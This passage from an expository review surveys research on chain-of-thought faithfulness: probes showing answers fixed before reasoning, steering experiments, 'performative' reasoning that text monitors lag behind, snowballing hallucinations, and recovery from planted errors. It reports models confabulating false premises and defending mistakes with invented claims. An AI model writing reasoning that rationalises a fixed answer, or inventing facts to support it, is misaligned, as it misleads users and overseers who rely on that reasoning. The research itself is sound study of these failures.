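A more direct test is to look inside the model just before it begins to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports this test on five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Developers have trained these models to follow requests but not to reason at length. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action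 is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". For 500 training questions per task, Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the final colon, before any reasoning existed, and sorted them by the answer the model eventually gave. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

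The result, w, is a direction in activation space that runs from "no" towards "yes". The probe's score for each of 500 new questions is the cosine of the angle between w and the activations at the colon, which is high when the two point the same way. Cox and colleagues randomised whether "yes" was option A or B, so the probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for a letter.

They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

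| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---:|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The answer was thus almost fully predictable on two tasks and much less so on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most. With a chain of thought, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. This suggests that models work out the answer during the reasoning when they need to. On anachronisms, reasoning lowered Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy from 77.6% to 67.2%.

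Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. They then had GPT-5 edit the original reasoning slightly so that it implied the opposite answer. After these edits, 52% to 78% of the answers changed on the anachronism task, but only 10% to 38% changed on the social acceptability task.

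The models could therefore usually reach their answers without the reasoning, but contrary reasoning could often change those answers. A pre-committed answer of this kind is a strong default. In ordinary use, it may persist mainly because the model writes its own reasoning and seldom contradicts the default.

### Steering the answer, and the reasoning that results

To find out whether the direction w affects the answer and does not merely predict it, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote:

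x̃ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α pushes it towards "no". The researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer, increasing the size of α in steps. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w.

Steering along w often reversed the answer, and did so more often than the random pushes. The difference was clearest in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, because random pushes disturbed these larger models less. In the smaller models, the random pushes reversed up to about half of the answers, the rate expected from a model that has broken down and is guessing between two options.

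GPT-5-mini then judged the reasoning in the responses that had become wrong. It decided whether all the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them, which gives three kinds of faulty reasoning:

- In confabulation, the conclusion follows but at least one premise is false. One question stated that Mel finished a golf tournament above Ada. The steered model wrote that Ada had therefore finished above Mel, and accepted the claim that Ada came first.
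- In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. One steered model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.
- In what Cox and colleagues call hallucination, a premise is false and the conclusion does not follow either.

The two coherent patterns were less common than hallucination. Cox and colleagues checked the judge on a random sample of 200 responses, of which it had labelled 108 hallucination, 47 confabulation, 40 non-entailment and 5 sound. When the judge labelled the sample again, 81.5% of the labels were the same. Hallucination became more frequent as the steering grew stronger, so many of these failures probably reflect damage to the model's general ability to reason.

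Confabulation is harder to explain as damage from steering, because a model that invents the one false fact its conclusion needs is still building a coherent argument. In one sports example, a steered model stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. We would expect this if a belief about the answer determines which considerations the model writes down. In cases of non-entailment, the written reasoning supports the opposite answer, which Cox and colleagues take as a sign that the answer can also bypass that reasoning.

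They acknowledge a gap in that inference. They steered the model at every position after the prompt, including the words of the final answer, so the steering may have changed those words directly. Stopping the steering before the answer would show whether an altered belief carries through the reasoning by itself. The experiment also induced errors in models that had been right, so it shows how reasoning can adapt to an imposed answer, but not how many natural errors arise this way.

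### Weaker and stronger results in reasoning models

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC was considerably lower than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, where it exceeded 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering changed hardly any more answers than the random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the written reasoning. That is plausible, but their steering method may instead work poorly on such a model.

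The effect was stronger when models chose whether to call an external tool. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reasoning models make this choice before they deliberate about it. A linear probe predicted the choice with high confidence, in some cases before the first word of reasoning. Steering reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. Choosing whether to use a tool may take less working out than solving a problem, which could explain part of the contrast with GPT-OSS 20B.

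The most detailed measurements come from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which studied two large open-weight reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The paper compared how soon the models' final answers became predictable on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

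Three methods predicted the model's final answer at many points along each chain of thought. A probe used the activations up to that point. Forced answering interrupted the reasoning and made the model choose an option immediately. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model seemed likely to choose, or none if the text gave no clear sign.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model goes on deliberating in the text although its answer is already predictable with high confidence. Their performativity rate compares how steeply two accuracy curves rise along the chain:

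rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

For example, suppose position in the chain runs from 0 to 1, and accuracy rises linearly from 30% to 90% for the monitor and from 80% to 98% for the probe. The rate is the difference between the two slopes, 0.60 − 0.18 = 0.42. The paper also calculates this rate with forced answering in place of the probe.

| Model and method | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
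|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answering | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, forced answering | 0.334 | 0.185 |

A rate near zero means that the curves rise in parallel, but they can still be far apart. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe was somewhat ahead of the monitor. The probe was at a disadvantage there because Boppana and colleagues had trained it only on MMLU questions. Forced answering needs no training and shows the same difference between the two datasets, so the difference doesn't come from the probe alone.

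Model size also mattered. On MMLU-Redux, the answer was harder to predict at the start of the reasoning in smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's predictions started near chance. Small models may have to work out answers that a large model recalls from memory.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found a similar gap in nine open models. They checked at each step whether the right answer had become probable inside the model and whether the text had stated it yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 4.4% on a planning task and 89.7% on MMLU-Pro. In 58.0% of the mismatched steps, the internal signal hardly changed. Because this method tracks only the right answer, it cannot show how often models settle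 early on a wrong one.

### What a probe detects

A probe that predicts the final answer may be detecting a property of the question rather than a decision by the model. On the anachronism task, it could be detecting that something in the sentence is out of place. Cox and colleagues largely accept this. When they translated the direction w into words, the top results for some models included general concepts such as "impossible". They argue that if such a concept settles the answer in a given case, it is reasonable to call it the pre-committed answer. On this reading, "pre-committed" means only that the model has already computed what it needs to answer, not that the answer is final.

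A probe may also pick up the words the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained two probes on activations from just before the model named a wrong candidate, one to predict that candidate and the other to predict the model's final answer. With Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance, while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. The final answer became easy to predict only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion, with accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens before that point to 85.7% one token before it.

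The probe showed no early commitment on these puzzles. But on MMLU questions, with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, Han and colleagues could read the final answer much more strongly than the next candidate. This supports Boppana and colleagues' finding, since the questions and the type of probe were similar. The objection is weaker against Cox and colleagues' probes, which read the activations before the model has written any reasoning. But even those probes might pick up the facts that the model is about to mention.

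A probe may also predict an answer that the model would not give if it had to answer at that moment. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared probes with the answers that models gave when stopped partway through arithmetic problems that involve carrying. These answers changed a good deal during the reasoning and usually became reliably correct only near the end, although the probes could detect the carries throughout. Forced answering avoids this problem, and in Boppana and colleagues' study both it and the probe indicated that answers to recall questions come early.

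### When an early answer does harm

Most early answers are right. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the model's original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and used half as many tokens. If early commitment mainly caused errors, stopping this soon would have lowered accuracy far more.

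Cox and colleagues add that relying on an early answer can be efficient. A model that already has the right answer to an easy question gains little from working it out again. If it makes a mistake in its reasoning, it may do better to return to its first answer, even though the rationale is then spurious.

An early answer does harm when it is wrong and the reasoning fails to correct it, as happened when Qwen3-8B answered the car-wash question. Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses show how reasoning can either leave an early answer unexamined or test it. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe gave the same option more than 90% confidence throughout. When the model was asked for the output of a print statement in Python 3, the probe at first favoured the option that would be right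 in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the choices. At step 38 the model considered how Python 2 and Python 3 differ, and both the text and the probe moved to the right answer.

The Python case fits the argument at first, since the early reasoning strengthens a wrong belief. It ends differently because a decisive fact appears in the reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) likewise found that GPT-OSS-20B often revised its guesses on mathematical problems before reaching the commitment boundary.

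The written reasoning also shows fewer changes of mind when the probe's confidence stays high. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU-Redux, that confidence never fell below 90%. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occurred at 2.0% of the steps in these responses and at 4.5% in the others. A "wait" in the text is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but it is weak evidence because such remarks also appear where the probe detects none.

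### Predicting errors in advance

Researchers can sometimes tell in advance that a chain of thought will go wrong. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems in which quantities depend on one another. Before a model wrote its solution, a probe estimated which quantities the model represented as necessary. When a model calculated a quantity it did not need, the probe had already marked that quantity as necessary in between half and five-sixths of cases. In those cases, the unnecessary step came from a faulty plan rather than an unlucky choice of words. Unnecessary steps do not make the answer wrong, so to explain wrong answers, Ye and colleagues used probe readings taken while the model was writing its solution.

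*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) reports that, on three sets of mathematical problems, a classifier predicted whether the reasoning would succeed from the model's activations before the first word of reasoning. In some cases, adding activations from later steps did not improve the prediction. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.787 from the activations at the first step, almost as high as the 0.800 from the whole chain. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the first-step AUC was 0.686.

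A probe may make these predictions simply by detecting that a question is hard, since models fail more often on hard questions whatever answer they favoured at the start. The predictions therefore do not show that the model has settled on a particular wrong answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures the chance that a model will be right separately from the moment its own preference stops changing. A model can be likely to fail while still undecided, or settle early on a correct answer.

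## Early mistakes and whether later steps undo them

A chain of thought can also go wrong when the model hasn't settled on an answer at the start. The model may make an early mistake and base the rest of its reasoning on that mistake. The harm depends on how often models make such mistakes and how often they correct them later.

### Snowballing

In May 2023, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that models often defend a mistake with further false statements, which they reject when asked about them separately. They called this snowballing. They put three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4 and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5:

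- The prime task asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The right answer is always yes.
- The senator task asks whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college. The right answer is always no.
- The flight task lists 12 one-way flights and asks whether a series of them leads from one city to another. The right answer is always no.

The model can only support a wrong answer by making up a factorisation, a senator or a flight, and these are easy to check. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. In a new session without its earlier answer, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677.

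Zhang and colleagues ran the same check on the other wrong answers. Averaged over the three tasks, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain most of these claims. The rates may be somewhat too high, because every claim was false and a model that tends to answer "no" would have done well.

In these runs the models usually answered before explaining. GPT-4's first word was "yes" or "no" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT's 98%. Finding a route or testing whether a number is prime probably takes more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, so the models often committed to an answer they couldn't reliably work out. GPT-4 was wrong on about three-quarters of the primes, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it tended to answer "no".

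Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question to test what happens when the reasoning comes before the answer. The table compares the two conditions. "Rejected" is the share of wrong answers for which the model rejected its own false claim in a separate session.

| Task and model | Wrong, answer first | Rejected | Wrong, reasoning first | Rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
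| Flights, ChatGPT | 82.0% | 96.6% | 27.8% | 88.5% |
| Flights, GPT-4 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Primes, ChatGPT | 67.8% | 36.9% | 0.4% | 0 of 2 |
| Primes, GPT-4 | 74.8% | 92.5% | 7.4% | 94.6% |
| Senators, ChatGPT | 30.6% | 68.6% | 0% | – |
| Senators, GPT-4 | 87.0% | 74.3% | 0% | – |

When the models reasoned before answering, ChatGPT's errors fell from 902 to 141 of the 1,500 questions and GPT-4's from 1,251 to 58. Most of the remaining errors still involved false claims that the model rejected when asked about them separately. This happened in 123 of ChatGPT's 141 errors and 55 of GPT-4's 58. In one chain, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city when there were only two, then used the invented flight to continue the route. When asked separately, it answered that this flight did not exist.

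In this experiment, chain-of-thought prompting cut GPT-4's snowballed errors from 1,086 to 55, so it prevented far more snowballing than it caused. Zhang and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to training, which teaches a model to continue correct text but gives it little practice at continuing text that contains its own mistakes. They suggested training on examples that contain a wrong solution, an acknowledgement of the error and a correction. Reasoning models have since learned similar behaviour through reinforcement learning.

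### What a small error rate does to a long chain

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. The probability that a chain of T steps contains no error is then pᵀ. With an error rate of 2% and 30 steps, it is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If the model recovers from a share r of the chains that contain an error, then

P(right answer) = pᵀ + (1 − pᵀ) × r

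If half of the failed chains recover, about 77% end correctly (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the version without recovery to calculate how long a chain can be before its chance of success falls to s:

T = ln s / ln p

This gives an even chance of success after about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement in accuracy per step therefore allows much longer chains. Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk to argue that models which write one token after another are doomed.

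None of the assumptions holds exactly. For example, steps differ in difficulty. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep a counter by adding 1 at each step, whereas the models Sinha and colleagues tested failed to keep a running total that required looking up and adding a two-digit number.

Errors also cluster on particular questions. If the 2% error rate is an average of 0% on half of the questions and 4% on the other half, about 65% of 30-step chains have no errors, instead of 55%, because the errors fall on fewer chains. Some mistakes also don't affect the answer, such as those in a calculation that the model never uses.

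A more pessimistic theory lets the error rate grow with the length of the chain. Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, assume that if all earlier steps are correct, step l is correct with probability

min(λe⁻ˡ, 1)

where λ is a constant that depends on the standard of correctness. They motivate this with measurements on GSM8K, the set of math word problems. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the information that each token of a response shared with the reference answer fell roughly exponentially as responses grew longer. But harder questions tend to get longer responses, so the decline does not show that length causes errors.

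The assumed curve is also unrealistically steep for long chains. If λ is e¹⁰, the first ten steps always succeed, but step 11 succeeds only 37% of the time and step 13 only 5%. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, could look up and add 2,176 numbers in one response with at least 80% accuracy. If it never corrected itself, its error rate would have to be around 1 in 10,000 steps. Gan and colleagues adopted the curve for convenience and argue that their main conclusions hold under looser assumptions.

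### When earlier errors make new ones more likely

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether a model makes more mistakes once its own mistakes are in the text. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In each turn of a conversation, the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and reply with the new total. They scored each turn without regard to whether the previous total was right, so an earlier error was not counted again.

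Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn declined as the conversation went on. Without reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after an error-free history, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers suggest that because a model is trained to predict likely text, a history full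 of mistakes makes it more likely to produce further mistakes.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3's thinking mode, where accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when all the earlier replies were wrong. Prompting non-reasoning models to use a chain of thought did not remove the effect. Qwen3 did not receive its reasoning from previous turns, and its new reasoning did not refer to its earlier answers. Its result shows that a model can avoid the influence of old errors by reasoning afresh at each turn, but not whether it can recover from an error in the middle of a single chain.

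### A wrong first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied errors within single chains. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. Each model wrote 64 chains for each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then excluded the problems that a model solved every time or never.

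The researchers counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, so it is more like a first attempt than a first line. These steps averaged 1,355 tokens in a later part of the study. The researchers stopped the model after the first step and made it answer, then used that answer to classify the step as right or wrong. When the early answer was wrong, the DeepSeek model's accuracy at the end of the full chain was 40% lower on average. The drop was 43% for the hardest third of the accuracy range and 33% for the easiest. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

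Hard problems produce both bad first steps and wrong final answers, so this correlation does not show that the first step caused the failure. Grouping the problems by difficulty helps, but each group is broad. The hardest group includes both problems the model solved once in 64 attempts and problems it solved in a third of them. Some first steps counted as wrong may also contain no mistake, because a model that has to answer partway through a sound solution can easily give a wrong answer.

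To test causation, Liao and colleagues took the model's correct written solution to a problem and removed the sentences that announced the answer. They put the rest at the start of the model's reasoning, added the word "Alternatively" and let the model continue. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared in the text. One altered solution correctly derived the fraction 100/13 but then gave the sum of 100 and 13 as 103 instead of 113.

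This small change reduced the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% and Qwen3-8B's from 71.4% to 37.0%. Nothing else in the text changed, so the altered number must have caused the drops. This is a clear case of anchoring, at least in examples like this one, where the text contains enough for the model to see that the number is wrong. But the changed number came at the end of a complete solution, so the experiment does not show a small early mistake leading to bigger ones. Qwen3-8B also had the opposite problem, ending with a wrong answer more than a quarter of the time even when the solution it was given was correct.

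Liao and colleagues built a benchmark, LaBoR, from first steps that had actually gone wrong. They collected 667 first steps that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote for 100 competition problems. They removed those that led directly to a right answer and those from which this model or its 14-billion-parameter version recovered. This left 53 first steps, each from a different problem. Eight open-weight reasoning models attempted each problem both from scratch and by continuing from the faulty step.

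For most models, the faulty step lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, or two to six problems. Qwen3-235B, the most accurate at 47.2%, was unaffected. These losses are far smaller than the 40% in the correlation, even though the selection favoured errors that are hard to undo. Problem difficulty probably explains much of the correlation. But the comparison understates the effect of a bad start, because a model working from scratch on such hard problems will often begin badly too.

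### Where the answer settles

If a model's answer settles long before its reasoning ends, the later steps have little chance of correcting a mistake. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* locates this point with forced answers, which the experimenters obtained by cutting each chain after every sentence. They recorded the model's answer and its confidence pᵢ, the probability of the most likely next token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

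i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

GPT-OSS-20B wrote 3,119 chains for MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. The largest rise in a chain was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model tended to settle on its answer in a single sentence.

Where the boundary fell depended more on the model than on the task. Across four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems, Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Qwen3-14B also reached it early, and stopping the model when a probe detected the boundary saved a median of 48% of its tokens on MATH-500.

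The models often expressed doubt and rechecked their work after the boundary, but this hardly affected their answers. In every chain, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its level without reasoning and its level at the end. On AIME problems, the experimenters also changed 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning before the boundary and cut off the rest of the chain. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they instead changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary.

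That comparison is biased toward the paper's conclusion, because the model still had intact early reasoning when the later numbers were wrong, but no intact later reasoning when the early numbers were wrong. The answer changed in 28% of runs when half of the later numbers were altered, so the model does not simply ignore that part of the text.

The study also provides limited evidence about errors, because it covers only chains in which the model was wrong without reasoning and the reasoning made it much more confident in the right answer. It largely excludes chains in which a model settled on a wrong answer or gave up a right one. The study therefore shows that successful reasoning often continues after the answer has settled, but not how often models settle on wrong answers.

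The chains ended with correct answers, so the guesses that GPT-OSS-20B revised before the boundary were generally wrong, and revising them is evidence of recovery. The model's average confidence in these guesses was 0.69. The same guesses tended to recur when the model tried a problem again, with a median overlap of 0.71 between two chains, where 1 means identical sets. This is further evidence against the assumption of independent errors in the simple arithmetic.

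### Later solutions in the same chain

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, included chains that failed. Reasoning models often finish one solution and then try others before they answer. For five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, Jiang and colleagues compared the first solution with the later ones, leaving out the cases where both were right. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, the remaining cases divide as follows:

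| First solution | Later solutions | Share of cases |
|---|---|---:|
| Wrong | Wrong | 79.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 13.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 7.1% |

Jiang and colleagues treat figures like the 79.9% as the probability that a wrong first solution stays wrong. The actual probability is higher, because the total should exclude the 13.0% of cases that began with a right solution. Of the cases that began wrong, only 7.1 / (79.9 + 7.1), or about 8%, ended right. This share ranges from 1% to 8% across the ten combinations of model and dataset.

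In all ten, later solutions changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. These figures omit the cases that stayed right throughout, so the chance that further reasoning spoils a right solution is lower than 13.0% and can't be calculated from them.

Correction also seems to get harder as the chain grows. Jiang and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-8B with a message that its reasoning contained an error, which lay in the first fifth of the chain. When interrupted during its first solution, the model corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it did so in fewer than 5% of cases. In 64.2% it changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, and in 31.1% it did not correct anything.

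### Recovery from planted mistakes

Other researchers have planted text in a model's reasoning and let the model continue as if the text were its own. Results range from almost complete recovery to almost complete failure, depending largely on what they planted.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They planted four kinds of unhelpful thoughts: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and an incorrect solution to the right question. A smaller model wrote the incorrect solutions, which were complete, including a final answer.

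When the models were asked whether a text was useful, they recognised most of the rambling and unrelated reasoning as unhelpful, but they were much worse at recognising incorrect solutions. When the same texts were placed in the models' own reasoning, even the ones they could recognise greatly reduced their accuracy. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%.

Yang and colleagues read 30 failures in which the 70-billion-parameter model had started from a short piece of unrelated reasoning. In 28 of them, the model continued with the unrelated topic. It rechecked its reasoning at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to verify a detail of the wrong problem. Larger models were no better at recovering from these short distractions, and the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

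Telling the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when that text was an incorrect solution or full-length reasoning about an altered question. Even then, accuracy with these texts was at most about half its normal level.

Models recovered far better in von Recum, Girrbach and Akata's *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). They tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic problems that all the models had solved. They took each model's own chain, cut it at one of five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and changed the last step before the cut or, in one condition, rephrased everything up to that point. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical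 fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued each altered chain eight times.

In most conditions, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of eight continuations for nearly all problems. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five successive wrong steps, separated by some of the models' own reasoning. In one example, a model encountered the made-up claim that multiplying a two-digit number by 9 always gives 10 less than putting a 5 in front of the number. It wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the problem.

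Such expressions of doubt became more frequent right after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences. They seem to help. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, the paraphrase contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the reasoning model continued in the same confident style. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although the content stayed the same. It may also have harmed the models in other ways, so the result does not prove that the loss of doubt caused the drop in accuracy.

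The two studies are consistent if recovery depends on the rest of the text. In von Recum and colleagues' study, one step conflicted with a mostly correct chain that the models had written themselves, on a problem they were able to solve. In Yang and colleagues' study, the models began with text that was wrong or useless throughout, so they could detect the error only by going back to the original question.

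A model can also give a right answer without correcting its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the reasoning of four models. On one problem, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model carried the mistake through its reasoning to a conclusion of $20, but then gave the right answer, $18.

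On GSM8K problems, the three DeepSeek models gave a right answer after reasoning to a wrong conclusion in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected the error in the reasoning itself in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B more often made the correction in its reasoning, which reached a right conclusion in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500. It gave a right answer after a wrong conclusion in another 20.1% of cases on GSM8K and 10.8% on MATH-500.

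The models may have ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again when they wrote the answer. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question at that stage, and right answers still followed wrong conclusions. This makes it less likely that the models started again from the question, but they could have recalculated from the numbers in the reasoning.

These experiments all used open-weight models, mostly from 2025, because companies generally do not let outsiders insert text into the reasoning of their closed models. Liao and colleagues instead put the faulty first steps into the user's message for OpenAI's o4-mini and two other closed models. They saw a different pattern of results, but a model may treat a user's text differently from its own.

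### Recovery from a model's own mistakes

A model can often detect a planted mistake by redoing the calculation, because it probably would not have made that mistake itself. A natural mistake, however, may come from a misunderstanding that persists when the model checks its work.

Phan and colleagues also looked at chains without planted errors. Going by their figures, when the reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right only 0% to 11% of the time, depending on the model and the set of problems. These rates leave out mistakes that the models fixed before reaching a conclusion, so they understate recovery over the whole chain.

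Theron (2026) gives a more direct count in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*. Four non-reasoning models with 7 to 15 billion parameters worked through math problems step by step, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified the first wrong step in each chain. When tested on chains that people had already marked, Claude found the exact step 85% of the time. Theron kept only problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so the model was capable of solving each one.

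| Model | Right answers, all chains | Right answers, chains with an error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 9% |
| Phi-4 | 60% | 8% |

By Theron's counts, 231 of 2,017 chains with an error, or 11%, still ended in a right answer. If 11% of chains with an error recovered, rather than half, a 30-step chain with a 2% chance of error at each step would have about a 60% chance of ending in a right answer, instead of 77%.

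The gap between the columns suggests that the errors themselves lowered accuracy, since the models often solved the same problems when they avoided those errors. It does not show that the models relied too heavily on their mistakes. A wrong number leads to a wrong answer even if every later step is sound, and without a sign of an error, little prompts the model to recheck its earlier steps.

The models gave almost no such sign. Theron had them state after each step how confident they were in that step and in the solution so far. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was still between 95% and 100%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more in 8.7% of cases for Llama and in fewer than 2% for the other models.

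This agrees with earlier work on self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer without outside help. Theron cites Huang and colleagues, who found that models struggle with this and sometimes perform worse afterward, and Tyen and colleagues, who found that models cannot locate their reasoning errors but can fix them once told where they are. Reasoning models are better at locating errors. When von Recum and colleagues gave models faulty arithmetic solutions, GPT-4 found the first wrong step in 44.0% of cases and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in 91.0%, though o3's rate was only 64.3% on a word-sorting task.

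Stronger models do not necessarily correct a larger share of their own mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected theirs at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that a strong model makes few simple slips, so its errors tend to be deeper and harder to fix. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors. Claude detected only 10% but still corrected a larger share than the DeepSeek model did, so solving a problem again can evidently remove an error that the model never identified.

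Theron then tested whether the models could repair their errors if they were made to doubt the wrong step. He changed the stated confidence at the first wrong step to either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. All four models reached the right answer more often with the low figure, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. With an added instruction to rethink, the highest recovery rate was 38.5%. But when Theron put the same low confidence after correct steps, the models often abandoned sound reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 percentage points.

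## Numbers and suggested answers planted in the prompt

An anchor can also come from the prompt, as a stray number or a suggested answer. This kind of anchor allows the cleanest causal test, because researchers can remove it or change its value and see whether the answer changes too. A model's prior belief is harder to change without changing something else, because it is bound up with the question. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model every test item twice, with and without the material that might bias it, and counts only the difference between the two responses as bias.

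### Measuring the pull of a number

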